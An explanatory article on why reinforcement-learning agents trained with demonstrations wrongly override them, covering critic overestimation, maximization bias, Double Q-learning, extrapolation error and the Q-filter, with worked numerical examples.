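# Why a learner wrongly overrides its demonstrators: critic overestimation and extrapolation error

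## How a learner comes to override its demonstrator

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions that earn as much numerical reward as possible. Learning from reward alone is slow when reward is rare, so researchers often also give the program (the learner) recordings of a person or another program (the demonstrator) doing the task. The learner can then choose between the demonstrator's action and one of its own, and many methods make this choice with a learned estimate of how much reward each action will bring. If the estimate is higher for the learner's own action, the learner overrides its demonstrator. Overriding can let the learner outperform its demonstrator, but it can also replace a good action with a bad one if the estimates are wrong. Two known faults in learned estimates tend to bias them towards the learner's own action.

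### A robot arm and a hundred demonstrations

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide, lift and stack objects on a table, using 100 demonstrations that a person recorded in virtual reality. One task is to lift a block to a point in the air. Fifty times a second, the program reads the *state* s, here the positions of the objects, and issues an *action* a, made up of three numbers for where the gripper should move and one for how far apart its fingers should be. It then receives a *reward* r of −1 if the block is 5 centimetres or more from its target, and 0 if it is closer.

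The learner is trained to maximise the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with each reward multiplied by a *discount factor* γ for every step of delay. Nair and colleagues set γ to 0.98. If the block reaches its target after 40 steps and stays there, the return is about −27.7. If it takes 50 steps, the return is about −31.8, and if the block never arrives, the return approaches −50.

A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The *Q-value* of an action, written Q(s,a), is the expected return from "taking the action a, and thereafter following policy π" (Sutton and Barto, textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*). A robot arm's Q-values aren't known in advance, so the learner estimates them with a neural network, the *critic*. A second network, the *actor*, is the learner's policy, and training shifts it towards the actions the critic rates highest.

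The critic needs something to train on. One option is to wait until the attempt is over and use the return that the arm in fact received, which is called a Monte Carlo estimate. The more common option is the *Bellman target*,

r + γQ(s′,a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy would take there. Suppose the arm has just received −1 and the critic puts −30 on the next state and action. The target is then −1 + 0.98 × (−30) = −30.4. This is *bootstrapping*: one estimate serves as training material for another. It saves a great deal of waiting, and it also passes errors along. Had the true value of the next step been −35, the target would come out 4.9 too high, and the critic would learn that error together with the reward.

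Two components make this workable. A *target network*, a slowly updated copy of the critic, computes the targets. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a network without one as "chasing its own tail". A *replay buffer* stores past transitions (state, action, reward and next state) so the learner can train on them repeatedly. Nair and colleagues kept a second buffer for the demonstrations, and at every training step drew 128 demonstrated transitions alongside 1,024 of the learner's own.

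*Behaviour cloning*, the simplest way to use demonstrations, needs no critic. It trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated action in each recorded state, typically by penalising the squared distance between the policy's action and the demonstrated one. It ignores reward, so it copies the person's mistakes along with their skill, and the policy has little to guide it if it drifts into a state the recordings never reached. In the sliding task of Nair and colleagues, where the arm must shove a puck to a target beyond its reach, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded, so a learner that could never override its demonstrator would do badly.

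An *online* learner acts while it learns and adds the results to its data, whereas an *offline* learner has only a fixed dataset. That dataset doesn't show what would have followed from actions that nobody took, and, as Murphy points out, the offline learner has no way of trying them.

### Where the critic decides

A learner *overrides* its demonstrator when it follows its own action, or stops imitating, because its critic rates that action above the demonstrated one. The override is *wrongful* if the demonstrated action was actually at least as good. Methods make this comparison in three places.

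A learner overrides its demonstrator most visibly when its critic chooses the robot's next action. *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh, 2023) first clones the demonstrations into a separate policy, which stands in for the demonstrator in states the recordings do not cover. At every step the cloned policy and the actor each propose an action, and the robot carries out the one with the higher Q-value. On a real cloth-hanging task, this method did 2.4 times as well as the next-best reinforcement learning method. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) has no separate actor, and instead uses a critic to select among candidate actions from a diffusion policy, a generative model that proposes movements. This raised the success rate on every real-world task evaluated. That critic's training data included failures as well as successes, and a collection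 of good demonstrations would not contain those failures.

The comparison can also be part of the actor's training. Nair and colleagues trained their actor on both the critic's rating and a behaviour cloning loss. The cloning loss held the actor to imperfect demonstrations, so they switched it off wherever the critic rated the actor's own action higher, a rule known as the Q-filter. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026) uses a stricter version. For each sampled state, the critic scores the actor's action and one from the buffer, and the actor imitates whichever scores higher. With 20 demonstrations and human corrections during training, a real arm learned to pick up and insert a USB plug with 99% success in 30 minutes. HIL-SERL, an established method for learning from demonstrations and corrections on hardware, took about five hours.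 It is unclear how much of the speedup comes from the selection rule, since Wang and Wang also changed the critic's training and left the experiments that would separate the two for later. They acknowledge that noisy early estimates can make the actor imitate the worse action.

The last place where an override can occur is the Bellman target, which requires a next action, a′. Hu and colleagues use whichever of the two proposals the critic rates higher. When that is the learner's action, the critic's rating of it enters the critic's own training target, though the robot's behavior does not change at that moment. An override at execution at least produces an outcome that the learner can record, whereas one inside the imitation loss or the target takes effect before it has been tested.

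### Better, given what comes next

Whether one action is "in truth at least as good" as another depends on how the arm continues afterward. A Q-value usually estimates the return if the arm takes an action *and then continues as the learner would*. Suppose the demonstrator grips the block by one edge, which is the fastest way to the target for someone who can steady the block on the way up. The learner cannot yet do that, and drops the block nine times in ten. Under the learner's continuation the edge grip really is poor, and a perfectly accurate critic will give it a low value. A person watching would call the override a mistake, even though the critic correctly estimated the quantity it was trained to estimate. An override can therefore be called wrongful only if the continuation is fixed, and the natural choice is the one that the critic's training implies, applied to both actions.

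Methods differ on which continuation they assume. Wang and Wang train their critic on recorded returns, so a human correction gets credit for what the human went on to achieve with it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out a drawback in *ReF-HIL*: a robot's mistake also gets credit if a person then stepped in and rescued the attempt. Hu and colleagues' target assumes that every later step uses whichever of the cloned and learned actions is rated higher. These definitions of value measure different things, and none is the correct one. The same demonstrated action can be rated above the learner's action under one definition and below it under another.

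An override can also be wrong because the reward omits something the demonstrator knew, for example that a fast lift scratches the block. Exact Q-values would not prevent this error.

### The true gap and the difference in error

With the continuation settled, the arithmetic is short. Write a_L for the learner's action and a_D for the demonstrator's. Let Q̂ be the critic's estimate, Q the true value, and e = Q̂ − Q the error. Then

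Q̂(s,a_L) − Q̂(s,a_D) = [Q(s,a_L) − Q(s,a_D)] + [e(s,a_L) − e(s,a_D)].

The estimated gap equals the true gap plus the difference between the two errors. The learner overrides when the estimated gap is positive. The override is wrongful when the true gap is zero or negative but the error difference makes the estimated gap positive.

Suppose that in some state the demonstrator's grip is truly worth −28 and the learner's −31, a true gap of −3.

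| Error on learner's action | Error on demonstrator's action | Critic's ratings (learner, demonstrator) | Estimated gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | +20 | −11, −8 | −3 | no override |
| +2 | 0 | −29, −28 | −1 | no override |
| +5 | +1 | −26, −27 | +1 | wrongful override |
| 0 | −4 | −31, −32 | +1 | wrongful override |

The first row has by far the largest errors, but they cancel, so they don't harm the choice. We can therefore infer little about wrongful overrides from a critic's average overestimation alone. The important factor is whether the critic overestimates the learner's action *more* than the demonstrator's. In the last row, the critic overestimates neither action, but undervaluing the demonstrator's is enough to cause a wrongful override.

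Rating errors can also keep a learner tied to an inferior demonstrator. Hu and colleagues describe a case in which the best action is initially rated below the cloned policy's action. A learner that always takes the higher-rated action never tries the better one, so it never corrects the better action's rating. To avoid this, they choose randomly between the two proposed actions, with odds that favour the higher-rated one.

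If no estimate is off by more than Λ, the errors in two estimates can differ by at most 2Λ, when one is Λ too high and the other Λ too low. Such errors can therefore change the top-rated action only in states where the true gap is at most 2Λ, a condition that *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses in its analysis of learning with approximate values. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) observes that a large gap makes confusion more harmful but also less likely. When two grips are worth nearly the same, a critic will often confuse them, but little is lost. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) concludes that noise does its damage when the gap and the noise are of similar size and neither is small.

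That result is less comforting than it seems, because bootstrapping carries errors in the values of later states back to the actions that lead to them. The same paper adds that an action far worse than the best one can still be ranked highest if it leads to states whose values the critic has badly overestimated. For the arm, that action might be a grip that leaves the block in a position that appears in no recording.

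### Two reasons for the errors to favour the learner

If the errors on the two actions were random and alike, the learner would wrongly override the demonstrator about as often as it wrongly deferred when the actions were equally good. But the errors differ for two reasons.

One source of overestimation is selection among noisy estimates. Suppose the arm has tried each of twenty equally good grips a few times. Their average scores will differ by luck, and the highest average will very probably be an overestimate. Taking the highest score introduces this bias even if each estimate is unbiased. Murphy expresses this as the inequality E[max X] ≥ max E[X], meaning that the expected value of the highest score is at least as high as the highest expected score. The actor is trained to find actions that the critic rates highly, so the learner's candidate action has been selected in this way. The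 demonstrator chose a grip without consulting the critic, so there is no comparable reason to expect the critic to overestimate the demonstrated action.

The other cause is missing data. A critic rates any four-number action it is given, including grips that neither the person nor the arm has ever tried. Its ratings for those grips are guesses based on what the network learned about other actions. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting fault extrapolation error. Such a guess can be too low as easily as too high, and it can mislead a learner even when there is only one untried grip to consider. Repeating the grips already in the data makes their averages steadier and so weakens the first fault, but may do very little for a grip that is absent. In practice the two faults compound, because a learner searching for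 high ratings will find the guesses that happen to be too high.

Luo and colleagues train a robot that starts from 20 demonstrations and receives human corrections as it works. They use separate methods to keep the critic from undervaluing human-like actions and overvaluing unfamiliar ones. To prevent undervaluation, they train a second value estimate on successful human experience and clone a policy from that experience to propose a reference action. They penalise the main critic whenever its value for the reference action falls below the second estimate. To prevent overvaluation, they define a neighbourhood of human actions in each state and force the critic's value for any action outside it below that of the reference action. Inside the neighbourhood, the critic may still assign a higher value to the learner's action than to the human's, so the learner can still wrongly override the human.

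## Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates, 1993 to 2016

Of the two faults, the selection fault was discovered first. Suppose two grips are both truly worth −28, and the critic's estimate of each is independently one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. A quarter of the time both are too low, and the higher is −29. The rest of the time at least one is too high, and the higher is −27. The higher estimate therefore averages −27.5, half a point more than either grip is worth. This upward error is called *maximization bias*.

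The bias arises because only the highest estimate is used, and an estimate is more likely to be the highest when its error is positive. If the errors for the two grips were always equal, they could not change which grip had the higher estimate, and the bias would disappear.

Decision analysts know the same result as the *optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The picked option has at least as high an estimate as the truly best option, and at most as high a true value, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the noise, so the error on that option averages zero when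 estimates are unbiased, and the error on the picked option must average zero or more.

Smith and Winkler calculated an expected disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations for three options and 1.54 for ten, assuming equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors.

### Noise inside the training target

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed what this bias does to a learner that bootstraps. They had seen learning fail in tasks from robotics to chess, even where the network was capable of representing a good value function. They analysed *Q-learning*, a method for tasks with a limited list of actions. It has no separate actor, and its target is

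r + γ max Q(s′,a′),

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in the next state. The choice of the highest rating thus sits inside the critic's own training target.

Their analysis assumes that each rating equals a correct value plus an error, and that the errors are independent, average zero and fall uniformly between −ε and ε. Suppose also that all n actions in the next state are equally good. On average, n random points on an interval divide it into n + 1 equal parts, so the highest lies n/(n + 1) of the way up. On an interval from −ε to ε, that puts the expected error of the highest rating at

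c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

The target multiplies this excess by γ, so a single update is too high by γc on average. The excess is largest when all actions are equally good, and falls to zero when the best action is so far ahead that its range of error doesn't overlap with any other action's. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be near its maximum in fine-grained navigation, where many movements lead to places of about equal merit, and smaller in games, where there are often few good moves.

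With ten equally good actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the highest rating is too high by 9/11, or about 0.82, and the target is too high by about 0.74. If the same thing happens at every later step, each update adds a new 0.82 to the existing excess. The total excess x in the Q-values then settles where x = 0.9(x + 0.82), at about 7.4, which is more than seven times the largest possible error in a single rating. With γ = 0.98, the discount factor that Nair and colleagues used for their robot arm, the excess settles at about 40.

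Thrun and Schwartz then asked when this would ruin the policy. They considered tasks that pay a reward of 1 on reaching a goal and nothing before it. Discounting makes the correct values rise along the best path, because each step brings the reward closer. The learner needs that slope to find its way. If every update adds the full excess, the value one step before the goal becomes γ(1 + c), and the slope survives only if this is no more than 1. They therefore expected learning to fail whenever

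γ > 1/(1 + c).

For ten actions and ε = 1, the limit on the discount factor is 0.55. This case is extreme, since the noise is as large as the reward. A discount factor of 0.9 would be within the limit only if ε were below about 0.14.

Lowering the discount factor γ does not solve the problem in general, because it shrinks the value of distant rewards and leaves little difference in value between neighboring states far from the goal. Thrun and Schwartz also analyzed a case where the learner has all the later values right and overestimates only the first step of the path. With five actions and a path of 60 steps, no γ works unless ε is below 0.00943, less than 1% of the reward.

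Their experiments used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. It had five actions and received +1 at the goal and −1 for a collision. They tried six ways of representing the Q-values. The best was an instance-based method, which stores past examples and fits local curves through them, but even with this method learning failed completely at a discount factor of γ = 0.98. That failure alone doesn't prove that overestimation was the cause, since a high discount factor also makes learning harder in other ways. Better evidence is that one network often produced values that were too high by 10 or more, in a task where no return can exceed 1. Learning can succeed at γ = 0.98 in other tasks, as it did for the robot arm of Nair and colleagues.

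The analysis makes several assumptions that real critics violate. Thrun and Schwartz acknowledged, for example, that a network's errors are generally not independent. They suggested several remedies, including training the network on invented examples with low values wherever real data was sparse. Luo and colleagues' robot learner similarly forces down the values of actions far from anything a human did.

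*Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) analyzes positive and negative errors separately. Taking the maximum can amplify positive errors from one update to the next, while negative errors have a tighter bound. This difference is between two upper bounds, so it may not appear in a particular training run.

### One demonstrated action among ten

If the critic overrated every action by 7.4, the ranking would not change, so any wrongful override must come from errors that differ between actions. Suppose the demonstrator took one of the ten equally good actions, and the critic's errors on all ten are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, as before. Each action is then equally likely to get the highest rating, so the learner chooses a different action from the demonstrator's nine times in ten, even though the critic has no bias against the demonstrator.

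In those cases the critic overrates the learner's action by 0.82 on average and underrates the demonstrated one by 0.09, so the learner's action seems better by 0.91 when the true gap is zero. If the learner had proposed one action at random, it would have overridden the demonstrator only half the time. It does so more often because it proposes the best-rated of nine.

Overriding the demonstrator does no harm when the actions are equally good. The table gives the results when the demonstrated action is truly better than the other nine, with the same estimation errors.

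| True advantage of the demonstrated action | Chance of a wrongful override | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 16% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0% | 0 |

The loss is greatest when the demonstrator's advantage is about 0.9, close to the largest possible error in any one rating. Wrongful overrides stop only at an advantage of 2, where even the worst pair of errors can't reverse the order of the ratings. These results assume equal noise on every action, which favors the learner because ratings of untried actions are usually noisier.

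### Shrinking estimates toward a prior

A blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that picking the highest estimate may still be a sound decision, even though that estimate tends to be too high. If the learner has only the ten ratings to go on, and all are equally noisy, the action with the highest rating is the best bet, but the learner should expect its true value to be lower than its rating.

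Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy. Before looking at the estimates, the decision maker writes down a *prior*, a distribution of plausible true values. The decision maker then combines each estimate with the prior, weighting the two by their reliability, and chooses the option with the highest adjusted value. This lowers very high estimates, which are more likely to contain an upward error. If the prior and the noise are both normal with equal variance, the adjusted value lies halfway between the estimate and the prior's mean.

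If every action has the same prior and the same noise, this adjustment corrects the values but leaves their order unchanged, so it would not prevent any of the overrides in the table. It can prevent them if the prior reflects that a competent person chose one of the actions. Suppose the critic estimates the learner's grip at −27 and the demonstrator's at −28, while the prior means are −30 for an arbitrary grip and −28 for a demonstrated one. The values halfway between the estimates and the prior means are −28.5 and −28, so the learner keeps to the demonstration. As Ben-Haim observes of the Bayesian remedy in general, it is difficult to know where the distributions should come from. A prior that favors demonstrated actions too strongly would also block good overrides.

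Differences between the true values reduce the curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In one of their simulations, the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation of noise apart. The original paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations, but Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) raised it to 0.54 after an error was found in the simulation. The decision maker picks the best of these options only 73% of the time.

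### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

Thrun and Schwartz traced the noise to the network that approximates the values. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, showed that the bias also affects a learner that stores each value separately in a table, when the rewards or the transitions between states are random. His remedy, which needs no prior, is to use different estimates to select an action and to evaluate it.

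*Double Q-learning* keeps two tables, A and B, and learns from each new experience with only one of them, chosen at random. When it updates A, it looks up the action a* that A rates highest in the next state, but takes that action's value from B:

r + γ Q_B(s′,a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_A(s′,a).

When it updates B, the two swap roles. Suppose A picks an action because its estimate for that action is too high by chance. B has learned from different experiences, so A's error doesn't affect B's estimate. B's own error on that action is as likely to be negative as positive, and on average its estimate equals the action's true value.

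This removes the upward bias but can introduce a downward one. A sometimes picks an action that isn't the best, and B then gives an unbiased estimate of that action's value. On average, B's estimates can't exceed the value of the best action, and they fall below it whenever A might pick an inferior one. If all the actions are equally good, A can't pick a wrong one and the bias is zero. Van Hasselt wrote that the method is "not a full solution".

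The downward bias can be larger than the upward bias. In the row of the table above where the demonstrated action is better by 1, the highest of the ten ratings overestimates the best action's value by about 0.17 on average. With two independent sets of ratings, each as noisy as before, the first picks the demonstrated action 60% of the time, so the double estimate averages 0.6 when the true value is 1, an underestimate of 0.40. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proved that such cases exist for every version of the method he considered. He also cited earlier proofs that, for many common families of distributions, no estimator of the highest expected value is unbiased in every case.

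The best-known experiment in the 2010 paper uses roulette. The player can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, or walk away with nothing, which ends the game. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the best policy is to walk away. Van Hasselt ran 100,000 rounds of learning and updated the value of every action in each round. Q-learning estimated the value of every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67, or between $9.58 and $9.64 when the learning rate declined more slowly. Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster and showed no significant underestimation.

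These errors do harm because they are uneven across actions. The bets differ by at most a few cents, so the inflation hardly changes their order. Walking away ends the game, so its target contains no later choice and its value stays at zero. The inflation therefore makes every losing bet look better than leaving. A demonstrated action that finishes a task immediately would be at the same disadvantage against a learner's action that leads to many more choices.

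In van Hasselt's other experiment, a learner crosses a small grid and receives −12 or +10 at random for each step on the way to the goal. Double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was not much more accurate. Two critics can therefore have similar average errors and still differ greatly in how well they rank actions.

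*Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple task to show that overestimation can hurt or help. From the starting state, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a choice of eight actions, each with a reward equal to a small average plus random noise between −1 and 1. When the average was −0.1, going right was correct, and Q-learning learned this more slowly than Double Q-learning because it overestimated the value of going left. When the average was +0.1, going left was correct, and overestimation helped Q-learning find the correct policy fastest, while Double Q-learning underestimated the value of going left and settled on a worse policy. Maxmin Q-learning keeps several estimates of each action's value and uses the lowest, as does clipped double Q-learning, a 2018 technique for actor-critic methods. The number of estimates controls how far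 the bias shifts from positive to negative.

Double Q-learning corrects the training target but doesn't specify how the learner should choose its next action. Van Hasselt's learner averages its two tables, A and B, and usually takes the action with the highest average. With ten equally good actions and independent errors, it would still rank another action above the demonstrated one 90% of the time. The override could also separate selection from evaluation. If the learner used A to select the highest-valued action and B to compare it with the demonstrated one, the override rate would fall to 45%. A's highest-valued action would differ from the demonstrated one 90% of the time, and B would give it the higher value in half of those cases because B's errors played no part in the selection.

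### Measuring the bias in Atari games

By 2015, DQN, which combines Q-learning with a deep neural network, had reached human-level scores on many Atari 2600 games. It was unclear whether overestimation mattered at that scale. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) measured the overestimation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-Learning*, after first removing an assumption from the theory.

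Thrun and Schwartz had needed independent errors. Van Hasselt and colleagues considered m equally good actions whose errors add up to zero but are otherwise arbitrary. If the average squared error is C, the highest rating must be too high by at least

√(C/(m − 1)).

Some overestimation is guaranteed because the positive errors have to balance the negative ones. The largest positive error is smallest when m − 1 actions are overestimated equally and one action is underestimated enough to balance them. For ten actions with a mean squared error of 1/3, the variance of the uniform errors used above, this minimum is 0.19. The independent errors produced 0.82, so the guarantee is weak, but it holds for any source of error. The minimum also shrinks as actions are added, whereas the typical bias grows. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this difference to the very particular errors needed to reach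 the minimum.

They also showed that overestimation doesn't require random noise. They gave ten actions the same true value in each state, then fitted a separate curve to each action from exact values at a handful of states. Each action's data lacked two neighbouring states that other actions' data included. With moderately flexible curves, the highest of the ten estimates exceeded the true value by an average of 0.61 for one true function and 0.47 for another. With more flexible curves, which passed through every known point, the average error for the second function rose to 3.35 because the curves were less accurate between those points. The average error of double estimates stayed within 0.02 of zero in all three cases. A critic can therefore fit all of its data perfectly and still overestimate badly where data is missing.

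On Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's predicted values with the discounted rewards its trained policies then earned. The predictions were too high in all 49 games tested, by varying amounts, even though deterministic games and a flexible network should have favoured accurate estimates. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose far above the true values, and scores dropped as the overestimation began.

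Overestimation didn't always hurt performance. DQN played Pong optimally despite somewhat inflated values. Van Hasselt and colleagues noted that a uniform overestimate leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. But in practice the errors differ between states and actions, and bootstrapping spreads false information about which states are better.

Their algorithm, *Double DQN*, makes one change to DQN. The current network selects the next action, and the target network, which DQN already keeps, estimates that action's value. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93% to 115%. When games began from positions taken from human play, it rose from 47% to 88%, with no retuning of the other settings. Since only the target calculation had changed, these gains are good evidence that the bias had been harming DQN's decisions. Results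 varied by game, with the score rising from 70% to 180% in Asterix but falling from 63% to 21% in Centipede.

The target network is a recent copy of the network whose choices it scores, so the two share many errors and can both overestimate the same action. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two sets of Q-values on different samples of experience, which is closer to the original 2010 design. Their method overestimated less than Double DQN and outscored it in 47 of 57 games.

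## Letting the critic judge the demonstrations, 2017 to 2018

Double DQN made the learned values in a learner's own training target more accurate. At about the same time, researchers who worked with demonstrations also began using learned values to decide which demonstrated actions the learner should copy.

Researchers had a good reason to let the critic judge the demonstrations, because a learner that always imitates also copies its demonstrator's mistakes. Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD, 2017) uses an imitation loss to train its critic to rate each demonstrated action above every alternative. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) tested DQfD in a small grid world with two paths to the goal, using demonstrations of the longer path only. DQfD learned the longer path and stayed on it even after practising in the grid, although the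 shorter path earned a higher return. Gao and colleagues' own method, which has no imitation loss, found the shorter path once it could practise.

Nair and colleagues also wanted their robot arm to outgrow its demonstrations, most of which had failed at the sliding task. Their actor's training combines J, the critic's average rating of the actor's own actions, with the behaviour cloning loss,

L_BC = Σ ‖π(s_i) − a_i‖²,

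where π(s_i) is the actor's action, a_i is the demonstrated one, and the sum runs over the 128 demonstrated transitions in a training batch. Each update changes the actor's weights in the direction

λ₁∇J − λ₂∇L_BC,

where ∇ marks a gradient, the direction of steepest increase. The J term raises the critic's rating, and the cloning term reduces the distance from the demonstrations. Nair and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.001 and λ₂ to 1/128, so a gain of one point in the average rating offsets an increase of only 0.001 in the average squared distance. Under that much pressure to imitate, an actor can't improve much on the demonstrations, which is why they added the Q-filter.

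### The Q-filter and its results

The Q-filter multiplies each squared distance by either 1 or 0:

L_BC = Σ ‖π(s_i) − a_i‖² · 1[Q̂(s_i,a_i) > Q̂(s_i,π(s_i))].

The last factor is 1 if the critic's estimate Q̂ is higher for the demonstrated action than for the actor's, and 0 otherwise. At 1, the filter is open and the actor imitates at full strength. The filter is closed at 0, so the demonstrated action doesn't directly affect the actor's update, although the critic still trains on it. Imitation therefore fades state by state, without a preset schedule, as the critic comes to rate the actor's actions above the demonstrated ones.

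Under this formula, if the actor always found the critic's highest-rated action, no demonstrated action could be rated higher, and the filter would reject every demonstration, however good. The filter can accept a demonstrated action only where the actor's own action is rated below the critic's maximum. The ten-action example from the previous section had the same structure, where a learner that proposed its highest-rated action overrode an equally good demonstrator nine times in ten.

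The filter worked well as part of a larger method. Nair and colleagues compared this method with hindsight experience replay, which stores a second copy of each attempt with the object's final position as the goal. With demonstrations and the filter, the arm learned block pushing about four times as fast as with hindsight replay alone, and puck sliding about twice as fast. It also learned the lifting task, which it never did with hindsight replay alone.

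The next task was stacking blocks. The learner receives a "final" reward only when every block is in place, or a "step" reward for each block it places. With resets, some practice attempts start partway through a demonstration. The table gives median success rates.

| Task | Filtered imitation | Filtered imitation with resets | Cloning only | Cloning, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
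| 2 blocks, final reward | 99% | 97% | 65% | 65% |
| 3 blocks, final reward | 99% | 89% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 blocks, final reward | 1% | 54% | – | – |
| 4 blocks, step reward | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 blocks, step reward | 49% | 50% | – | – |
| 6 blocks, step reward | 4% | 32% | – | – |

Most of this success came from imitation, and less from the filter. When Nair and colleagues removed the cloning loss, the arm took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks and never succeeded at the longer tasks. When they kept the cloning loss but removed the filter, the arm again learned to stack three blocks more slowly, but the results for taller towers were mixed. Nair and colleagues suggest that the step reward made the arm less dependent on demonstrations, so bad ones mattered less. They had also rejected more than half of the stacking demonstrations, usually because the tower fell, which left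 the filter fewer bad actions to remove. The evidence for the taller towers is thin, with two training runs for four and five blocks and one for six.

In the last column of the table, Nair and colleagues cloned the demonstrations first and then trained the actor with an untrained critic. The critic's updates destroyed the cloned policy within the first epoch. Training the critic beforehand on stored data didn't help, because that data did not include the actor's own behavior.

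### How an error can keep the filter closed

In the first section's example, the demonstrator's grip is truly worth −28 and the learner's −31. If the critic rates the demonstrator's grip at −27 and the learner's at −26, the learner's grip has the higher rating, so the filter removes this state from the cloning loss.

The closed filter has removed the force that opposed the critic's error, so only the critic's gradient now acts directly on the actor in this state, and it points towards grips with even higher ratings. Suppose the critic gives −24 to a nearby grip that is truly worth −33. The actor shifts towards it, because the critic's error rises faster than the true value falls. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger proved in 2018, under simplifying conditions, that actors exploit critic error. The shift raises the learner's lead over the demonstrator in the critic's ratings from 1 point to 3. Before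 the shift, lowering the learner's rating by 2 points would have reopened the filter, but now it would not.

The filter can reopen. The arm may try the new grip and drop the block, and training on that failure can lower the critic's rating of the new grip. The rating of the demonstrated grip may also rise as the critic trains on it. The actor uses the same network weights in every state, so imitation in similar states where the filter is still open can pull it back toward the demonstrated grip.

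This chain is deduced from the update rule. Neither Nair and colleagues nor later work criticising the Q-filter followed a demonstrated state through all of its steps. In *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL*, Dimitrov and Spigler (2026) measured something close to the chain's end point, though in a method without a Q-filter. They simulated a tumour with drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells and built a teacher, a dosing controller that cured it. A policy cloned from the teacher also cured it in 30 out of 30 tests. When they trained the cloned policy further with Soft Actor-Critic, an actor-critic method that also rewards varied behaviour, the cure rate fell to zero within 1,000 updates.

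Dimitrov and Spigler next compared the critic's ratings of the teacher's dose and the failed policy's dose in each state on the teacher's route to a cure. The critic rated the failed policy's dose higher in 96% of states, by 1.26 points on average. The gap was largest, at 1.83 points, in the phase when the teacher holds a precise maintenance dose.

These ratings fit the idea that the critic led the actor away from the teacher, but Dimitrov and Spigler say they don't prove it. An actor trained to maximise a critic will usually outscore any other policy on that critic. The ratings may also be correct. They estimate the return if the failed policy takes over after a single dose, and a cure requires 200 consecutive days of control, so one correct dose might achieve very little. Comparing the ratings with actual returns would show whether they are wrong, but Dimitrov and Spigler compared them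 only with each other.

Their experiment also casts doubt on whether an open filter would have helped. They added a permanent penalty for departing from the cloned policy, and the policy collapsed just as quickly at all three strengths they tried. But even the strongest penalty was only about as large as the rewards for a single step, while the bonus for a cure was 10,000, so a stronger penalty might have prevented the collapse.

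### What good demonstrations leave open

A wrong override begins when the critic overrates the learner's action. Gao and colleagues explain why a critic trained only on good demonstrations might do this. Q-learning raises the value of a demonstrated action that leads to reward. If the data contains no bad actions from the same state, it doesn't show whether the demonstrated action was a good choice or whether any action would have done as well, so training doesn't lower the values of the other actions. In a neural network, the same update can also raise those values, because all the values share weights.

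Their remedy, *Normalized Actor-Critic*, starts from a smoothed version of the highest rating in a state,

V(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q̂(s,a)/α),

where the sum runs over all available actions and α controls the smoothing. The policy chooses each action with probability exp((Q̂(s,a) − V(s))/α), so it prefers highly rated actions without always taking the top one. Let y be the training target for the demonstrated action a. Ordinary soft Q-learning changes the critic's weights in proportion to

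(y − Q̂(s,a)) ∇Q̂(s,a),

whereas the normalised method uses

(y − Q̂(s,a)) [∇Q̂(s,a) − ∇V(s)].

The added term, ∇V(s), is the average of the actions' gradients, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. If a change to the weights would raise every rating in the state equally, the two gradients cancel and the weights stay the same. Suppose instead that a table stores ten equally rated actions separately, and the target is one point above the demonstrated action's rating. Soft Q-learning raises that rating and leaves the other nine alone. The normalised term raises it nine-tenths as much and lowers each of the others one-tenth as much. The full method also includes a term that moves V(s) towards its own target, which shifts all the ratings in the same direction.

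Gao and colleagues tested this in Torcs, a racing game, with nine possible actions and 300,000 transitions from an expert program. Q-learning failed completely with only the demonstrations. Every method could eventually learn by driving, but only DQfD and the normalised method started from a relatively high score. They then made the expert take its worst-rated action in 30% of its decisions. The normalised method handled these corrupted demonstrations better than DQfD or behaviour cloning.

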